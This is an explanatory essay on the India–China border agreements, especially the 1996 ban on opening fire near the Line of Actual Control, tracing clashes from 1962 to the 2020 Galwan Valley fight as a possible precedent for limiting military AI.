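# The India–China rule against gunfire on the Himalayan border as a precedent for limiting military AI

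## Where is the disputed border, and how was it fought over before the agreements?

India and China share a long Himalayan border and have never agreed on its course. A 1996 agreement forbids both armies to open fire within two kilometres of the line between them. On 15 June 2020 their soldiers fought with stones, clubs and iron rods in the Galwan Valley, in the Indian territory of Ladakh. Twenty Indians died and, by China's own count, four Chinese. Nobody fired a gun, though both countries have nuclear weapons. This contrast drew much criticism, mostly from people who did not know what the two governments had signed, Kumar notes in *India-China Border Agreements*, an article for the United Service Institution of India, a military think tank.

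The no-firing rule (the 1996 ban and the practice of not using firearms when patrols meet) may have kept a brawl from growing into a war, but it may also have pushed soldiers toward using clubs. The same uncertainty applies to any agreement in which rivals give up one kind of weapon without settling their dispute, including a limit on advanced AI in military systems.

### The Line of Actual Control

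The Line of Actual Control (LAC) separates Indian-held from Chinese-held territory and differs from the border that either country claims. In the west, China holds Aksai Chin, a high plateau of about 38,000 square kilometres that India regards as part of Ladakh. In the east, China claims about 90,000 square kilometres that India governs in the state of Arunachal Pradesh. Both figures come from *Text of Raksha Mantri Shri Rajnath Singh’s Statement in Lok Sabha* (Singh, 2020), in which India's defence minister also told parliament that the two countries had "no common perception of the entire LAC".

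Officials divide the border into three sectors: the Western (Ladakh), the Middle (Himachal Pradesh and Uttarakhand) and the Eastern (Sikkim and Arunachal Pradesh), according to The Hitavada's *Border ‘Harvest’* (2026). The two governments disagree on the border's length. Sanjay Kulkarni, a retired Indian general who commanded troops in Arunachal Pradesh, told Rana (2026), in *‘Face-offs with pla not new, but we must be alert’*, that India counts 3,488 kilometres and China about 2,000.

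The dispute differs at the two ends of the border. In Arunachal Pradesh, it concerns the McMahon Line, which British India and Tibet agreed on in 1914 and which China rejects. India holds that the line follows the crest of the mountains. According to Kulkarni, China's fallback position is that even if the line were valid, it would run along the valley floor, which would put the whole range on the Chinese side. In Ladakh, the two countries start from different colonial-era lines, one with Aksai Chin inside India and one with it outside.

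Delimitation settles where a boundary runs, and demarcation then marks it on the ground (India's World). India and China have not finished delimitation. China maintains that the only LAC is the one of 7 November 1959, which Premier Zhou Enlai set out in letters to foreign leaders. The map Zhou attached in 1962 was not to scale and came with no detailed description of the line (Gokhale, *Stabilizing the Border*, 2023). India rejected that line in 1959 and 1962, and its foreign ministry did so again in September 2020 (Embassy of India in Sweden, *Official Spokesperson's response to queries on the recent media report*, 2020).

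Over about four years, a joint group of Indian and Chinese officials and officers tried to compare maps of the border. They exchanged maps of the Middle sector but got stuck on the Western sector, and the work stopped in the spring of 2003 and never resumed. India blames Chinese unwillingness. Gokhale, more cautiously, suggests that the two depictions of the Western sector may simply have differed too much. Kumar cites a July 2020 press report in which a Chinese envoy argued for leaving the matter alone because clarifying the line could create new disputes. That reason is self-serving but not absurd, since a government that puts its version on paper will find it harder to retreat from later. In August 2026 the two countries' special representatives on the boundary gave an expert group the job of advancing an early, partial delimitation. Xinhua's *China-India boundary meeting reaches 8-point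 consensus* (2026) reports that the group must first agree on its own terms of reference.

Each army patrols up to where it believes the line to be, so where those beliefs differ, both armies patrol the same strip of ground and regard it as their own. In 1976 a government committee, the China Study Group, set India's patrol limits in Ladakh as a series of numbered patrolling points, which begins at the Karakoram Pass, according to The Quint. *Impasse at the LAC* (Mehta, 2023) counts roughly a dozen stretches where the two countries disagree and attributes hundreds of Chinese transgressions a year to them. Indian patrols cross too, as Pema Khandu, the chief minister of Arunachal Pradesh, told reporters in October 2026 (Sultan, 2026, *Arunachal CM calls India-China border face-offs 'transgression, not intrusion'*).

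When two patrols meet in such a strip and neither gives way, a face-off begins. Most are uneventful. In Kulkarni's account, the Chinese settle at a spot and the Indians settle opposite them. Both sides live in tents for a week or so, as long as the rations last, with "no firing and no abuse". They leave after officers have talked and winter has come.

Some standoffs last for weeks. In April 2013 about fifty Chinese soldiers pitched tents on the Depsang plains in Ladakh, and Indian troops set up camp 300 metres away. At a border meeting, the Indian side asked the Chinese to return to their original position. The Chinese officers produced a 1959 map that showed the site in Chinese territory, while China's foreign ministry told the press that the soldiers had never crossed the line. Mehta records that both camps left after about three weeks, on terms that neither government published.

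In such a case, each side can sincerely accuse the other of trespass. The official explanations have hardly changed since. After face-offs in Arunachal Pradesh in October 2026, China's foreign ministry said its patrols complied with the agreements, and India's said tension arises when Chinese troops depart from established patrolling patterns (Free Press Journal, *China Responds To Reports Of India-China Border Face-Offs In Arunachal Pradesh*, 2026).

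Overlapping limits explain where patrols collide better than how often they do. The limits already overlapped throughout the 1990s, when both armies mostly avoided contact. Gokhale, a former head of India's foreign service, dates the change to 2007–08, after which Chinese patrols took up more forward positions and face-offs became more frequent. Even allowing for his Indian perspective, a confrontation still requires someone to decide to take advantage of the unclear line.

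### From the 1962 war to Sumdorong Chu

India and China once fought each other along the border by ordinary military means. In the 1950s China built a road across Aksai Chin, through land India considered its own, to connect Tibet with Xinjiang. Relations worsened further in 1959, when the Dalai Lama fled from Tibet to India. In *Three Agreements and Five Principles Between India and China*, Swaran Singh thinks that the Dalai Lama's arrival did more than anything else to change the mood between the two governments.

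War broke out on 20 October 1962, lasted about a month and ended in a Chinese victory. China then withdrew its troops from the north-east but kept Aksai Chin. In one battle, at Walong in the east, India counted 364 of its soldiers dead, Chinese sources put the Indian dead at 750, and the Chinese lost 198. The LAC in its present sense is roughly the line left by this war.

The next serious fighting came in 1967 at Nathu La, a pass between Tibet and Sikkim, which was then a kingdom under Indian protection. There the two armies' soldiers stood 20 to 30 metres apart, closer than anywhere else on the border. In August Chinese troops dug trenches that the Indians thought were on the Sikkim side, and the Indians began to string barbed wire along the ridge to mark where they thought the boundary ran. On 7 September this led to a scuffle that injured men on both sides.

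Four days later, Indian engineers began laying another stretch of wire. By the Indian account, an argument turned into shoving, the Chinese went back to their bunkers, and within minutes they fired a machine gun at Indians who had no cover. China said the Indians fired first. Both armies brought in artillery and mortars, and the fighting lasted three days. On 1 October they fought again for a day at Cho La, a few kilometres to the north.

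India's defence ministry reported that 88 Indians and 340 Chinese were killed in the two battles. The Chinese figures are 101 Indians killed, 65 at Nathu La and 36 at Cho La, and 32 Chinese killed at Nathu La, with no number for Chinese deaths at Cho La. The two governments' counts of Indian dead are fairly close, but India's count of Chinese dead is about ten times China's.

The last fatal shooting was much smaller. On 20 October 1975, gunfire killed four men on a patrol of the Assam Rifles, an Indian paramilitary force, at Tulung La, a pass in Arunachal Pradesh more than 5,000 metres up. India's foreign ministry said that about 40 Chinese had ambushed the party of five well inside Indian territory, on ground that India had patrolled for years (statement reproduced in Arpi 2025). China said that the Indians had crossed the line and fired at a Chinese post, according to The Wire's summary.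 No figure for Chinese deaths, if there were any, has come out, according to StratNews Global's *Tulung La, 1975*.

Nirupama Rao, a former Indian foreign secretary and ambassador to China, described the firing at Tulung La in The Hindu as "an ambush, plain and simple". Popular accounts sometimes leave it out, as though it had been an accident, and date the last firing to 1967.

In 1986 the two armies confronted each other again, in the valley of the Sumdorong Chu, a river in the Eastern sector. According to Gokhale, they disagreed, as before, about where the border ran, and China placed the valley on its own side of the 1959 line. The stand-off continued through 1987 and was still unresolved when relations began to improve. Deccan Herald's chronology of the border notes that no shots were fired.

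Relations thawed in December 1988, when Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi visited Beijing. After five years of talks, the two countries reached a first agreement in 1993 on keeping the peace along the LAC. In August 1995 a joint working group agreed to dismantle the four military posts that stood closest together, and in November 1996 the two countries signed the agreement that contains the ban on opening fire.

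The ban cannot be the reason the shooting stopped, because the last soldiers killed by gunfire on this border died in 1975, and the two governments didn't prohibit gunfire until 1996. For the 21 years in between, their armies held their fire without such a written rule, even during the standoff at Sumdorong Chu. Shivshankar Menon, who steered the 1993 agreement on the Indian side, has called the deaths of 2020 the first among troops since 1975.

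Lack of contact is not a good explanation for the quiet years either, at least in Ladakh. India kept its forces away from the line there after the 1962 war and resumed patrols in 1976, so the quiet years began just as the two armies became more likely to meet. The 1996 agreement seems to have put in writing a restraint that both armies already practised. It is harder to tell whether it strengthened that restraint, because from 1996 onward either the habit or the rule could explain why soldiers held their fire.

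### Containment and displacement

The agreements of 1993 and 1996 are what diplomats call confidence-building measures, agreed steps such as notice of military exercises or limits on conduct that are meant to make surprise and misreading less likely. They aim to prevent escalation, a rise in the violence, scale or geographical spread of a conflict, without settling the underlying dispute. At Nathu La, for example, soldiers went from shoving to firing machine guns within minutes, and to using artillery soon after.

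A restriction on a weapon can have two effects that are easy to confuse. It can keep a clash from escalating (containment), and it can cause the contest to shift to weapons, places or methods that it leaves open (displacement).

Suppose a pub that has trouble on match days starts serving beer in plastic cups. The rival supporters still hate each other, but a man who would have swung a glass now swings his fist, and his opponent gets a bruise instead of an injury that might have needed surgery. In the same fight, the rule has produced both displacement, because the men used another weapon, and containment, because the fight stayed minor. The landlord could still end up worse off if customers start to fight every week because they no longer fear a broken glass.

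It is hard to establish what the no-firing rule caused. Crediting it with containing a clash requires thinking that the clash would otherwise have grown, and blaming it for displacing violence to other weapons requires thinking that soldiers used clubs because guns were off limits. Soldiers had already hurt each other at close quarters in the scuffle of 7 September 1967, 29 years before anyone signed a ban on firing. Hand-to-hand fighting on the Line of Actual Control (LAC) is therefore weak evidence of displacement when taken alone. Weapons that soldiers made in advance for a fight without guns would be better evidence.

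## What do the border agreements forbid?

Between 1993 and 2013, India and China signed five agreements on how their troops should behave along the Line of Actual Control (LAC). Four forbid the two armies to use any force against each other. The ban on opening fire is one sentence in the second agreement, in an article that also covers hazardous chemicals and hunting.

### 1993: respect for an undefined line

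Talks on the first agreement began in 1992, based on an Indian draft. The two governments could not easily promise to respect a line whose position they disputed, so India distinguished the boundary each country claimed from the ground its soldiers held. This let both countries sign without China giving up its 1959 line or India accepting it. Gokhale reports that the negotiation then went quickly.

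India and China signed the *Agreement on the Maintenance of Peace and Tranquility* in Beijing on 7 September 1993. Under its first article, neither side may use or threaten force against the other "by any means". Both must respect the Line of Actual Control (LAC), and soldiers who cross it must pull back as soon as the other side cautions them.

That last duty makes sense where both sides agree on where the line runs. But in a strip that both armies patrol, each patrol can tell the other to leave. The agreement's only remedy is for the two sides to check disputed segments together "when necessary".

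Much of the rest leaves the details to future talks. The governments undertook to keep their forces near the LAC to a "minimum level", reduce them to ceilings, avoid exercises above a certain size in certain zones, and work out verification (ways for each side to check whether the other was complying). They did not set the ceilings, sizes, zones or methods.

### 1996: the ban on opening fire

The two foreign ministers signed the second agreement in New Delhi on 29 November 1996, and both countries ratified it, according to Swaran Singh. It has twelve articles. Article I is another general ban. Neither side may use its military capability against the other, and troops in the border areas may not attack or threaten the other side.

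*Fact-Sheet on Agreements Signed* (1997), a summary printed in the Journal of Peace Studies, gives the numerical limits in some of the later articles. Under Article IV, the two armies should avoid exercises of more than one division (about 15,000 troops) close to the LAC and must give notice of any exercise larger than a brigade group (about 5,000). Article V bars combat aircraft from flying within ten kilometres of the line without prior notice to the other side. Unarmed transport planes, survey planes and helicopters may fly up to the line.

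Within two kilometres of the LAC, Article VI bars both sides from opening fire, setting off blasts, using hazardous chemicals, causing "bio-degradation" or hunting with guns or explosives. Practice on shooting ranges is exempt, as Liu explains in *Why are Indian and Chinese soldiers fighting with fists, sticks and rocks?*, an article for the South China Morning Post.

The article's words "neither side shall open fire" make no exception for a fight, and the article also covers face-offs. When patrols meet because they disagree about the line "or any other reason", they must restrain themselves and avoid escalation, and the two sides must consult at once. Critics in 2020 said that such provisions were peacetime procedure and had nothing to do with a violent clash, according to Firstpost's *Galwan Valley face-off* (2020). They had a point about the setting, since the article reads rather like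 a safety regulation and its declared purpose was to prevent "dangerous military activities".

The agreement sets a two-kilometre limit but never fixes the line from which to measure it. If India's version of the LAC and China's lie six kilometres apart, a patrol halfway between them is three kilometres from each. On a literal reading, Article VI does not cover that patrol, although the two armies are likely to meet there. A soldier closer to the other army's version of the line can be inside the zone on that army's map and outside it on his own. The general bans on force apply in both places, but they contain no rule about guns.

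In Article X, the negotiators accepted that some provisions could not take full effect until the two countries reached a common understanding of where the LAC runs. They promised to speed up that work, exchange maps of the whole line, and find interim ways to apply the agreement. The map work stopped in 2003, so the interim period has not ended.

Article IX gives either side the right to ask for an explanation if it doubts that the other is keeping the agreement. B.R. Deepak, a China scholar at Jawaharlal Nehru University in Delhi, complained in 2020 that China had abused the article by building up its own side of the border and then invoking the article when India tried to do the same. This is an Indian view, but it fits the text, which gives nobody the job of assessing the explanation.

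### Why the limits on heavy arms had little effect

On paper, the most ambitious part of the 1996 agreement is Article III. It lists the weapons that the two sides would reduce or limit near the border:

- combat tanks and infantry combat vehicles
- guns of 75 millimetres or more, including howitzers
- mortars of 120 millimetres or more
- surface-to-surface and surface-to-air missiles

It also covers troop numbers. Firstpost took this to mean that the two governments could not deploy heavy artillery against each other, which overstates the rule. They only had to stay within agreed ceilings inside agreed zones, and they never agreed on the ceilings or the zones.

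India and China first had to decide what a fair limit would be. Both agreements call for "mutual and equal security", but a joint group of experts tried and failed to define the phrase in 1994 and 1995 because of the terrain. The Tibetan plateau on the Chinese side is mostly flat and easy to build roads on, while the mountains on the Indian side are steep and prone to landslides. If both armies withdrew by the same distance, Chinese troops would still be on the plateau, used to the altitude and able to drive back quickly, while Indian troops would have to climb again and take time to acclimatize.

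India therefore wanted equitable cuts rather than equal ones, according to *Cooperative Monitoring for Confidence Building* (Sidhu and Yuan, 1999), a study for Sandia National Laboratories, an American government laboratory. China accepted the idea in principle, and Article III names terrain, roads and the time needed to bring in troops as factors to consider, but nobody turned them into a figure. Gokhale, a former Indian diplomat, finds no sign of serious talks on force reduction after 1998. He says India gave priority to managing face-offs and clarifying the line.

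Force limits also seemed unnecessary at the time. Sidhu and Yuan point out that the altitude and climate already made it hard to mass troops on the border, and that both armies had thinned out their forces without a treaty. India reportedly withdrew 35,000 men from the Eastern sector in the early 1990s. Limits would have constrained the two countries little then, but more later, as they built roads and could bring in heavier forces.

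China did agree on such limits with Russia. The two signed an agreement on confidence-building measures in April 1996, seven months before China signed the one with India, and another in 1997 that capped troops and weapons within a 100-kilometre border zone. Gokhale says this worked because the terrain was similar on both sides, so neither army gained an advantage from an equal withdrawal, and because the two governments had already rebuilt their political relations. In his account, the force cuts resulted from trust rather than creating it.

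Without zones and ceilings, India and China could each move tanks and howitzers toward the LAC without exceeding any agreed limit. They still had a duty to keep forces to a minimum, and India's defence minister, Rajnath Singh, reminded parliament of it in September 2020, as reported in The Week's *Armed forces ready for all contingencies* (2020). But each government decides its own minimum, and a government that feels threatened will decide that it needs more troops. The rules on gunfire, aircraft and exercises fared better because their thresholds were already in the treaty and did not depend on a second negotiation.

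### 2005 to 2013: a drill for face-offs

The next agreement, *Modalities for the Implementation of Confidence Building Measures in the Military Field* (2005), is a protocol that spells out how to apply the earlier ones. It sets a procedure for face-offs between Indian and Chinese patrols. Both must stop their activities, advance no further, and return to their bases at the same time. They must also inform their headquarters, which consult each other if necessary. Throughout, neither side may use or threaten force. The soldiers must treat each other with courtesy and may not leave marks or signs at the site.

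The protocol's rule is better for a disputed strip than the 1993 rule, which requires the patrol on the wrong side of the line to leave and so depends on someone knowing where the line is. Under the protocol, both patrols leave, and nobody has to settle who was trespassing. The ban on marks serves the same purpose, since a painted rock or a flag could later be used as evidence of a claim.

The protocol also tightened the rules on exercises and aircraft. An army planning an exercise above brigade size must announce it 15 days ahead and give its type, area, duration and the units involved. If one side believes a military aircraft from the other has entered its airspace, it can call a flag meeting (a meeting of local commanders at the border) within 48 hours. The other side then has four weeks to investigate its own air force and report back.

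In 2012 the two governments set up a standing channel between their foreign ministries, the *Working Mechanism for Consultation and Coordination on India-China Border Affairs* (2012). A senior diplomat from each country heads it, and military officers also take part. It meets once or twice a year and can hold an emergency meeting only if both sides want one. Its members may discuss border incidents but not how to settle the boundary.

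The fifth agreement came in October 2013, six months after Chinese soldiers pitched tents at Depsang. Kumar observes that most of the border agreements followed a transgression or standoff. The *Border Defence Cooperation Agreement between India and China* (2013) forbids each side's patrols to follow the other's where the two countries disagree about the LAC. It also commits both countries to share information about exercises, demolition work and unmarked mines, and to consider a hotline between their military headquarters.

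Article VIII requires both sides in a face-off in a disputed area to show "maximum self-restraint", refrain from force and threats, and "prevent exchange of fire or armed conflict". No other sentence in the five texts mentions both gunfire and face-offs. The article has no two-kilometre limit, so it also covers a patrol halfway across a wide disputed strip.

Gokhale thinks the procedures worked well enough to prevent any major standoff between 1993 and 2013. They were less successful afterwards, even though there were more written procedures than ever.

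### Carrying a gun and firing it

Article VI forbids soldiers to open fire, but they may still carry rifles on patrol, and no article regulates whether the rifles are loaded. None of the agreements requires the border to be free of firearms, and it is not, although people often describe it that way.

After the deaths in the Galwan Valley on 15 June 2020, Rahul Gandhi, a leader of India's opposition Congress party, asked why the soldiers had gone "unarmed to martyrdom". India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, replied on Twitter on 18 June that "all troops on border duty always carry arms, especially when leaving post". He said the men at Galwan did too, but that by a long-standing practice, which he traced to the agreements of 1996 and 2005, soldiers do not use firearms in a face-off. *Indian troops on border duty carry arms* (Onmanorama, 2020) reports the exchange.

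Jaishankar chose the word "practice" well, because the rule he described combines two agreements. The 1996 agreement forbids gunfire near the line, and the 2005 protocol forbids force in a face-off but never mentions firearms. He left out the 2013 agreement, which would have supported him best.

A ban on firing takes less trust to accept than a ban on carrying guns. Both patrols keep their rifles and can shoot back if the other side breaks the rule. Under a ban on carrying guns, each army would have had to trust that the other's patrols had left their rifles behind, or find a way to search them, and a patrol that obeyed the rule would have been helpless against one that cheated.

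The rule depends on orders and discipline at every encounter, so one frightened soldier can break it. A government can also loosen it without changing the treaty, by giving its commanders more freedom. ThePrint's *India changes rules of engagement at LAC after Galwan Valley clash* reports that India did this after the Galwan Valley clash.

The five texts also contain no exception for self-defence. The United Nations Charter preserves that right for every state, so the anger in India raised a serious question about whether soldiers must hold their fire while others club them to death. Nobody can answer it from the border agreements alone.

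### Were clubs and stones a loophole?

The 1996 agreement does not contain the loophole that many media reports in 2020 claimed the Chinese army had found. EurAsian Times' *As India, China Reach Consensus* describes those reports. The Sunday Guardian makes the milder claim that China exploited India's restraint by using weapons other than firearms, which may be true as a description of tactics.

| Agreement | Force in general | Gunfire | How it ends |
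|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | No force or threat of force "by any means" | No separate rule | No exit clause |
| 1996 | No use of military capability against the other side | No opening fire within two kilometres of the LAC | Six months' notice by either side |
| 2005 | No force or threat of force in a face-off | No separate rule | Lapses if the 1996 agreement ends |
| 2012 | No rule | No rule | By consent of both |
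| 2013 | No force or threat of force in a face-off | Both sides must prevent an exchange of fire in a face-off | By consent of both |

A soldier who attacked another with an iron rod during a face-off in 2020 violated four agreements. Shooting the other soldier would have violated the same four, two of them in two ways. The words "by any means" cover attacks with rods and rocks, even if the negotiators did not have them in mind. They probably did not, as Firstpost suggests when it argues that the 1996 agreement "obviously did not envisage" blunt force used to kill.

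The rule against gunfire held on the night of 15 June 2020, although the general ban on force was broken. Rajnath Singh told parliament that the violence of the Chinese forces was "in complete violation of all mutually agreed norms", The Wire reported. The word "all" is an exaggeration for that night, since neither army opened fire.

One likely reason is that the general ban is hard to apply in the moment. Soldiers who block each other's way will push, and it is unclear when pushing becomes force. Each side can say that the other pushed first, or that it was only removing trespassers from its own ground. A gunshot leaves much less to argue about. The two sides can still dispute who fired first, as they did after Nathu La in 1967, but everyone nearby knows that somebody has fired.

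The wording can't be the whole explanation, though. Gunfire is far more dangerous than a shove, both to the men present and to two nuclear-armed governments that would have to respond to it, so soldiers had good reason to fear it regardless of the treaty. Because the clearer rule also covered the deadlier act, we can't tell from Galwan alone how much the clarity contributed.

### What the agreements lack

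The lack of an agreed line is the most obvious defect, and it weakens nearly every other provision. The agreements also provide no way to inspect weapons. In 1993 the two governments promised to work out "effective verification measures", but six years later Sidhu and Yuan found that verification and implementation received "scant mention" in the two main agreements. They thought both governments understood the value of verification but were not yet willing to allow it. Chinese analysts worried that openness would expose their army's weaknesses. India had accepted some monitoring in principle but was in no hurry to carry it out.

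Sidhu and Yuan proposed starting joint monitoring on a modest scale at the Spanggur Gap, a pass in Ladakh about two kilometres wide that had been an important position in the 1962 war. Seismic and magnetic sensors would detect people and vehicles, cameras would show what had set them off, and officers from both countries would read the data in a shared centre. They tested the layout in a computer simulation. They saw little potential at the time for jointly monitoring the limits on heavy arms. Such sensors would have detected a column of trucks, but probably not a stack of clubs. Gokhale points out that the 1993 and 1996 agreements have no specific provisions on drones.

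There is no arbiter to rule on disputes either. If the two sides disagree about who broke a rule, they can only discuss it, by holding a flag meeting, asking for clarification or raising the matter in the consultation mechanism set up in 2012.

The agreements also set no penalty for a breach. A government that feels wronged can leave the 1996 agreement with six months' notice, but that would end both the two-kilometre ban on gunfire and the 2005 procedure for face-offs, making its own soldiers less safe.

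## What happened in the Galwan Valley on 15 June 2020?

The fight began over two tents and a small observation tower, which Chinese soldiers had put up near a bend in the Galwan river and Indian soldiers took down. It lasted about six hours, mostly in the dark, more than 4,200 metres above sea level. The two governments still disagree about whose ground it was, who struck first and how many Chinese died.

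### From April to the June pullback

In April 2020 China diverted troops from an exercise in Tibet to the border with Ladakh, according to *Negotiating the India-China Standoff* (Chadha, 2024), a paper for the think tank Carnegie India. India responded with its own deployments. China also dates the trouble to April but blames India. Zhao Lijian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said that Indian troops had been building roads and bridges at the Line of Actual Control (LAC) in the Galwan Valley and had continued despite repeated Chinese protests (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Zhao Lijian's Regular Press Conference on June 19, 2020*).

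India replied the next day, in a statement published by the Embassy of India, Berlin (2020), that everything it had built was on its own side. Both complaints could be true. India doesn't deny building, and China, which says it had to "strengthen management and control" along the border, doesn't quite deny sending reinforcements.

Zhao said that Indian soldiers crossed the line before dawn on 6 May and put up barricades that blocked Chinese patrols. India said that in early May Chinese troops blocked Indian patrols on a route the patrols had long used. Elsewhere, soldiers brawled near Pangong Lake in Ladakh on 5 May, and soon afterwards on the border of Sikkim. India counted four Indians and seven Chinese injured in a fight on 10 May. Singh told parliament that in mid-May Chinese troops tried to cross the line at three more places in Ladakh. Nobody died in these encounters, but they gave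 soldiers on both sides good reason to expect a fight the next time they met.

Local officers could not settle the matter, so on 6 June, at China's suggestion, the generals responsible for all of eastern Ladakh met and agreed that both sides would pull back in steps. According to Chadha, commanders that senior had never met before. India's Ministry of External Affairs said in *Phone call between External Affairs Minister, Dr. S. Jaishankar and Foreign Minister* (2020) that officers on the ground met regularly over the following week and made "some progress".

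The two governments later gave different versions of the deal. Zhao said that India had promised not to patrol or build beyond the mouth of the Galwan river. At his press conference on June 24, 2020, he added that the generals had agreed on observation posts on either side of the river mouth, and that India had then gone back on this by demanding the removal of the Chinese post. India said that both sides had agreed to respect the LAC and not change the status quo, and that China was misrepresenting the talks. The two accounts therefore conflict on whether the generals had approved the Chinese post or whether it breached their agreement. Outsiders can check little of this, because the two governments issued separate statements after the meeting, and the passages that Chadha quotes from them contain only general commitments to peace.

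### The night of 15 June

In July 2020, Reuters published the fullest reconstruction of the fight, in a report carried by The Wire. Its reporters spoke to relatives of 13 of the dead, officials in Delhi, and two soldiers of the same regiment who had not taken part. Their evidence about the fight is therefore mostly second-hand and comes almost entirely from Indian sources.

Colonel Santosh Babu, who commanded the 16th Bihar Regiment, led a small party to tents near Patrolling Point 14, where they argued with a small group of Chinese soldiers. At some point the Indians took down the tents and a tower. Soon afterwards a much larger Chinese force pelted them with stones and attacked them with iron rods and nail-studded clubs. The fighting took place on a ledge barely four metres wide above the river. Some of the Indians escaped to the ridge in the dark, realised that their colonel was missing,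 went back for him and were attacked again. Babu died in the fighting. A soldier elsewhere in the area overheard radio calls to regional headquarters for reinforcements.

Some reinforcements probably arrived. Reuters reported that all 20 Indian dead belonged to Babu's regiment, but Mohan, citing army sources, lists three men from the Punjab Regiment and three from artillery regiments among them. If Mohan is right, artillerymen died in a fight with sticks and stones, and the common account of a single patrol walking into an ambush describes only the start of the fight.

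The Chinese army's newspaper, the PLA Daily, published its version eight months later. Shukla (2021) translates long passages of it in *China admits four PLA soldiers, including a battalion commander, were killed*. According to the newspaper, a regimental commander, Qi Fabao, waded into the waist-deep river with a few men to negotiate. Indian troops, who outnumbered the Chinese several times over, came out from behind the cliffs and hit Qi with steel pipes, clubs and stones. A battalion commander, Chen Hongjun, led a charge to rescue him and died. More Chinese troops then arrived and drove the Indians off.

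Some of this reads like legend, such as the drowning soldier who calls out to a comrade to take care of his mother. But Gulf News' *China acknowledges 4 deaths in 2020 border clash with India* (2021), a reprinted New York Times article, also notes that the Chinese and Indian descriptions broadly match. According to Janes' *China reveals four PLA soldiers died in June 2020 border clash*, the video China released with its account shows an hours-long confrontation involving many troops from both armies, some with sticks and iron rods.

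China took ten Indians prisoner and released them on 18 June. That day the Indian Army announced that no soldier was missing, and on 19 June Zhao said that China held no Indians "at present". Both statements were accurate after the release, but neither disclosed that China had taken prisoners.

### Who started it?

| Point in dispute | India's account | China's account |
|---|---|---|
| Friction in the spring | Chinese troops massed near the line and blocked Indian patrols | Indian troops built roads, bridges and barricades at and across the line |
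| Terms of 6 June | Both sides respect the LAC and change nothing | India stays behind the river mouth, and posts go up on either side of it |
| Location of the tents | India's side of the LAC | China's side of the LAC |
| What Indian troops did | Stopped an attempt to build in breach of the agreement | Crossed the line and demolished Chinese tents |
| First attack | By Chinese troops, and planned | By Indian troops, on officers who had come to talk |

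Although they accuse each other, both governments accept that the generals had agreed to ease tension, that the Chinese had put something up at the site, and that Indian soldiers set out to stop or remove it. China also says its officers had come to talk. The Indian government's statements don't mention a conversation at the site, but a soldier's relative told Reuters that there was an argument before the fight. Under the 2005 procedure, both parties should have returned to their bases.

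India has the better case on the location. The Wire placed the site on a satellite image and found that it lay on India's side of even the line that China claimed in 1960. But India made its own position less clear. On 17 June its foreign ministry said the Chinese structure was "on our side of the LAC", and on 20 June it said "just across the LAC", which could mean either side.

India's account of Babu's mission has also shifted. Officials told Reuters in 2020 that he had gone to check whether the Chinese had withdrawn and dismantled their structures, as promised. According to the citation for his posthumous medal, reproduced in The Quint's *Galwan Martyr Accorded Maha Vir Chakra* (2021), his task was "to establish an observation post in face of the enemy". According to a memorial to the dead, the Indian soldiers first "evicted" a Chinese observation post and then reached Patrolling Point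 14, where the fight broke out. Citations are written to praise, but India had no reason to make an inspection sound like a provocation. Babu was probably there to replace a Chinese post with an Indian one, which India would regard as policing its own land.

China's story also changed. In June 2020 Zhao said that the Indians had demolished Chinese tents. In February 2021 China's defence ministry said that the Indians had crossed the line "to set up tents" (Hong Kong Free Press, 2021). The Indians may have done both, but the later version leaves out the awkward fact that China had tents there.

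None of this establishes which side struck first. When Reuters published its reconstruction, China had given no evidence that the Indians attacked, and India had not published a full account of the clash.

### How the Indian soldiers died

On 16 June the Indian Army raised its count of the dead from three to 20. It said in a statement printed by NDTV (2020) that 17 more men had died after suffering critical injuries and exposure to sub-zero temperatures. Two days later it counted 76 injured, none critically. It expected 58 to be back on duty within a week and the other 18, in hospital at Leh, within about 15 days, according to The Week (2020).

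By 18 June, every Indian soldier hurt at Galwan was either dead or expected back at work in about two weeks, though a six-hour fight with clubs would probably leave some men badly hurt but alive. The most likely explanation is that men with serious injuries did not survive a freezing night at that altitude, and that some of them would have lived if a hospital had been close. The army did not describe the rescue, so we can only infer that it was slow, but the darkness, the narrow ledge and the length of the fight must all have delayed it.

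The river also killed some of the men. Families told Reuters that soldiers had pushed each other into the fast-flowing water and that others had fallen in. An official in Delhi said that searchers pulled bodies out the next morning and that some of the men had died of hypothermia. But the weapons alone were enough to kill. Of five death certificates that Reuters saw, three recorded ruptured arteries in the neck and two recorded head injuries from "sharp or pointed objects". The military hospital in Ladakh would not discuss causes of death, so nobody outside the army can say how many of the 20 died from blows, drowning or cold.

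### How many Chinese died?

China confirmed no deaths until 19 February 2021, when the PLA Daily named four dead soldiers. Three, including Chen, died in the fighting, and the fourth, Wang Zhuoran, drowned while crossing the river. The newspaper did not present this as a complete count, but when a reporter asked whether it meant that no other Chinese soldier had died in the standoff, foreign ministry spokeswoman Hua Chunying answered, "Yes, I understand that's the case" (Inquirer's *China reveals four soldiers killed in June 2020 border clash with India* (2021)).

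Higher figures began to circulate within a day of the clash. The Indian news agency ANI cited unnamed sources who said intercepted messages showed 43 Chinese casualties. The Free Press Journal's *India-China standoff* (2020) makes clear that this number included both the dead and the seriously injured. Shukla writes that anonymous Indian officials were soon saying close to 40 had been killed. This may be the same estimate, since "casualties" is easily misread as meaning only deaths.

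Other estimates of Chinese deaths are no better supported. An American intelligence official suggested 20 to 30 dead without giving evidence in public. The Russian state news agency TASS put the number at 45 in February 2021 and named no source. The Klaxon, an Australian newspaper, claimed that at least 38 Chinese soldiers had drowned. It relied on a group of social media researchers, according to NDTV's *Chinese Soldiers "Panicked Into Retreat" In Galwan, 38 Drowned*. The Pioneer's *China officially admits 5 military officers, soldiers killed in Galwan Valley clash* (2021) misreports the official announcement by listing Qi among the dead, although he survived.

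The most useful Indian testimony comes from Lieutenant General Y.K. Joshi, a senior commander who oversaw the later talks. He said that Indian troops had counted more than 60 Chinese being carried away on stretchers, but he refused to estimate how many were dead. His count makes China's figure of four dead look low but doesn't rule it out. China had an obvious motive to understate its losses, and India had one to exaggerate them. Four is best read as a minimum, but no higher number is well supported. The largest estimate of Chinese dead is about ten times China's own figure, as it was after the battles of 1967.

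### Did the soldiers prepare their weapons?

The clubs with nails driven through them, and the rocks wrapped in barbed wire that The Week mentions, must have been made before the clash. One official in Delhi described the fighting to Reuters as a "free-for-all" in which men used "whatever they could lay their hands on", but that fits only the stones, which were lying around, and perhaps some of the rods, which could have come from the tents or from building work.

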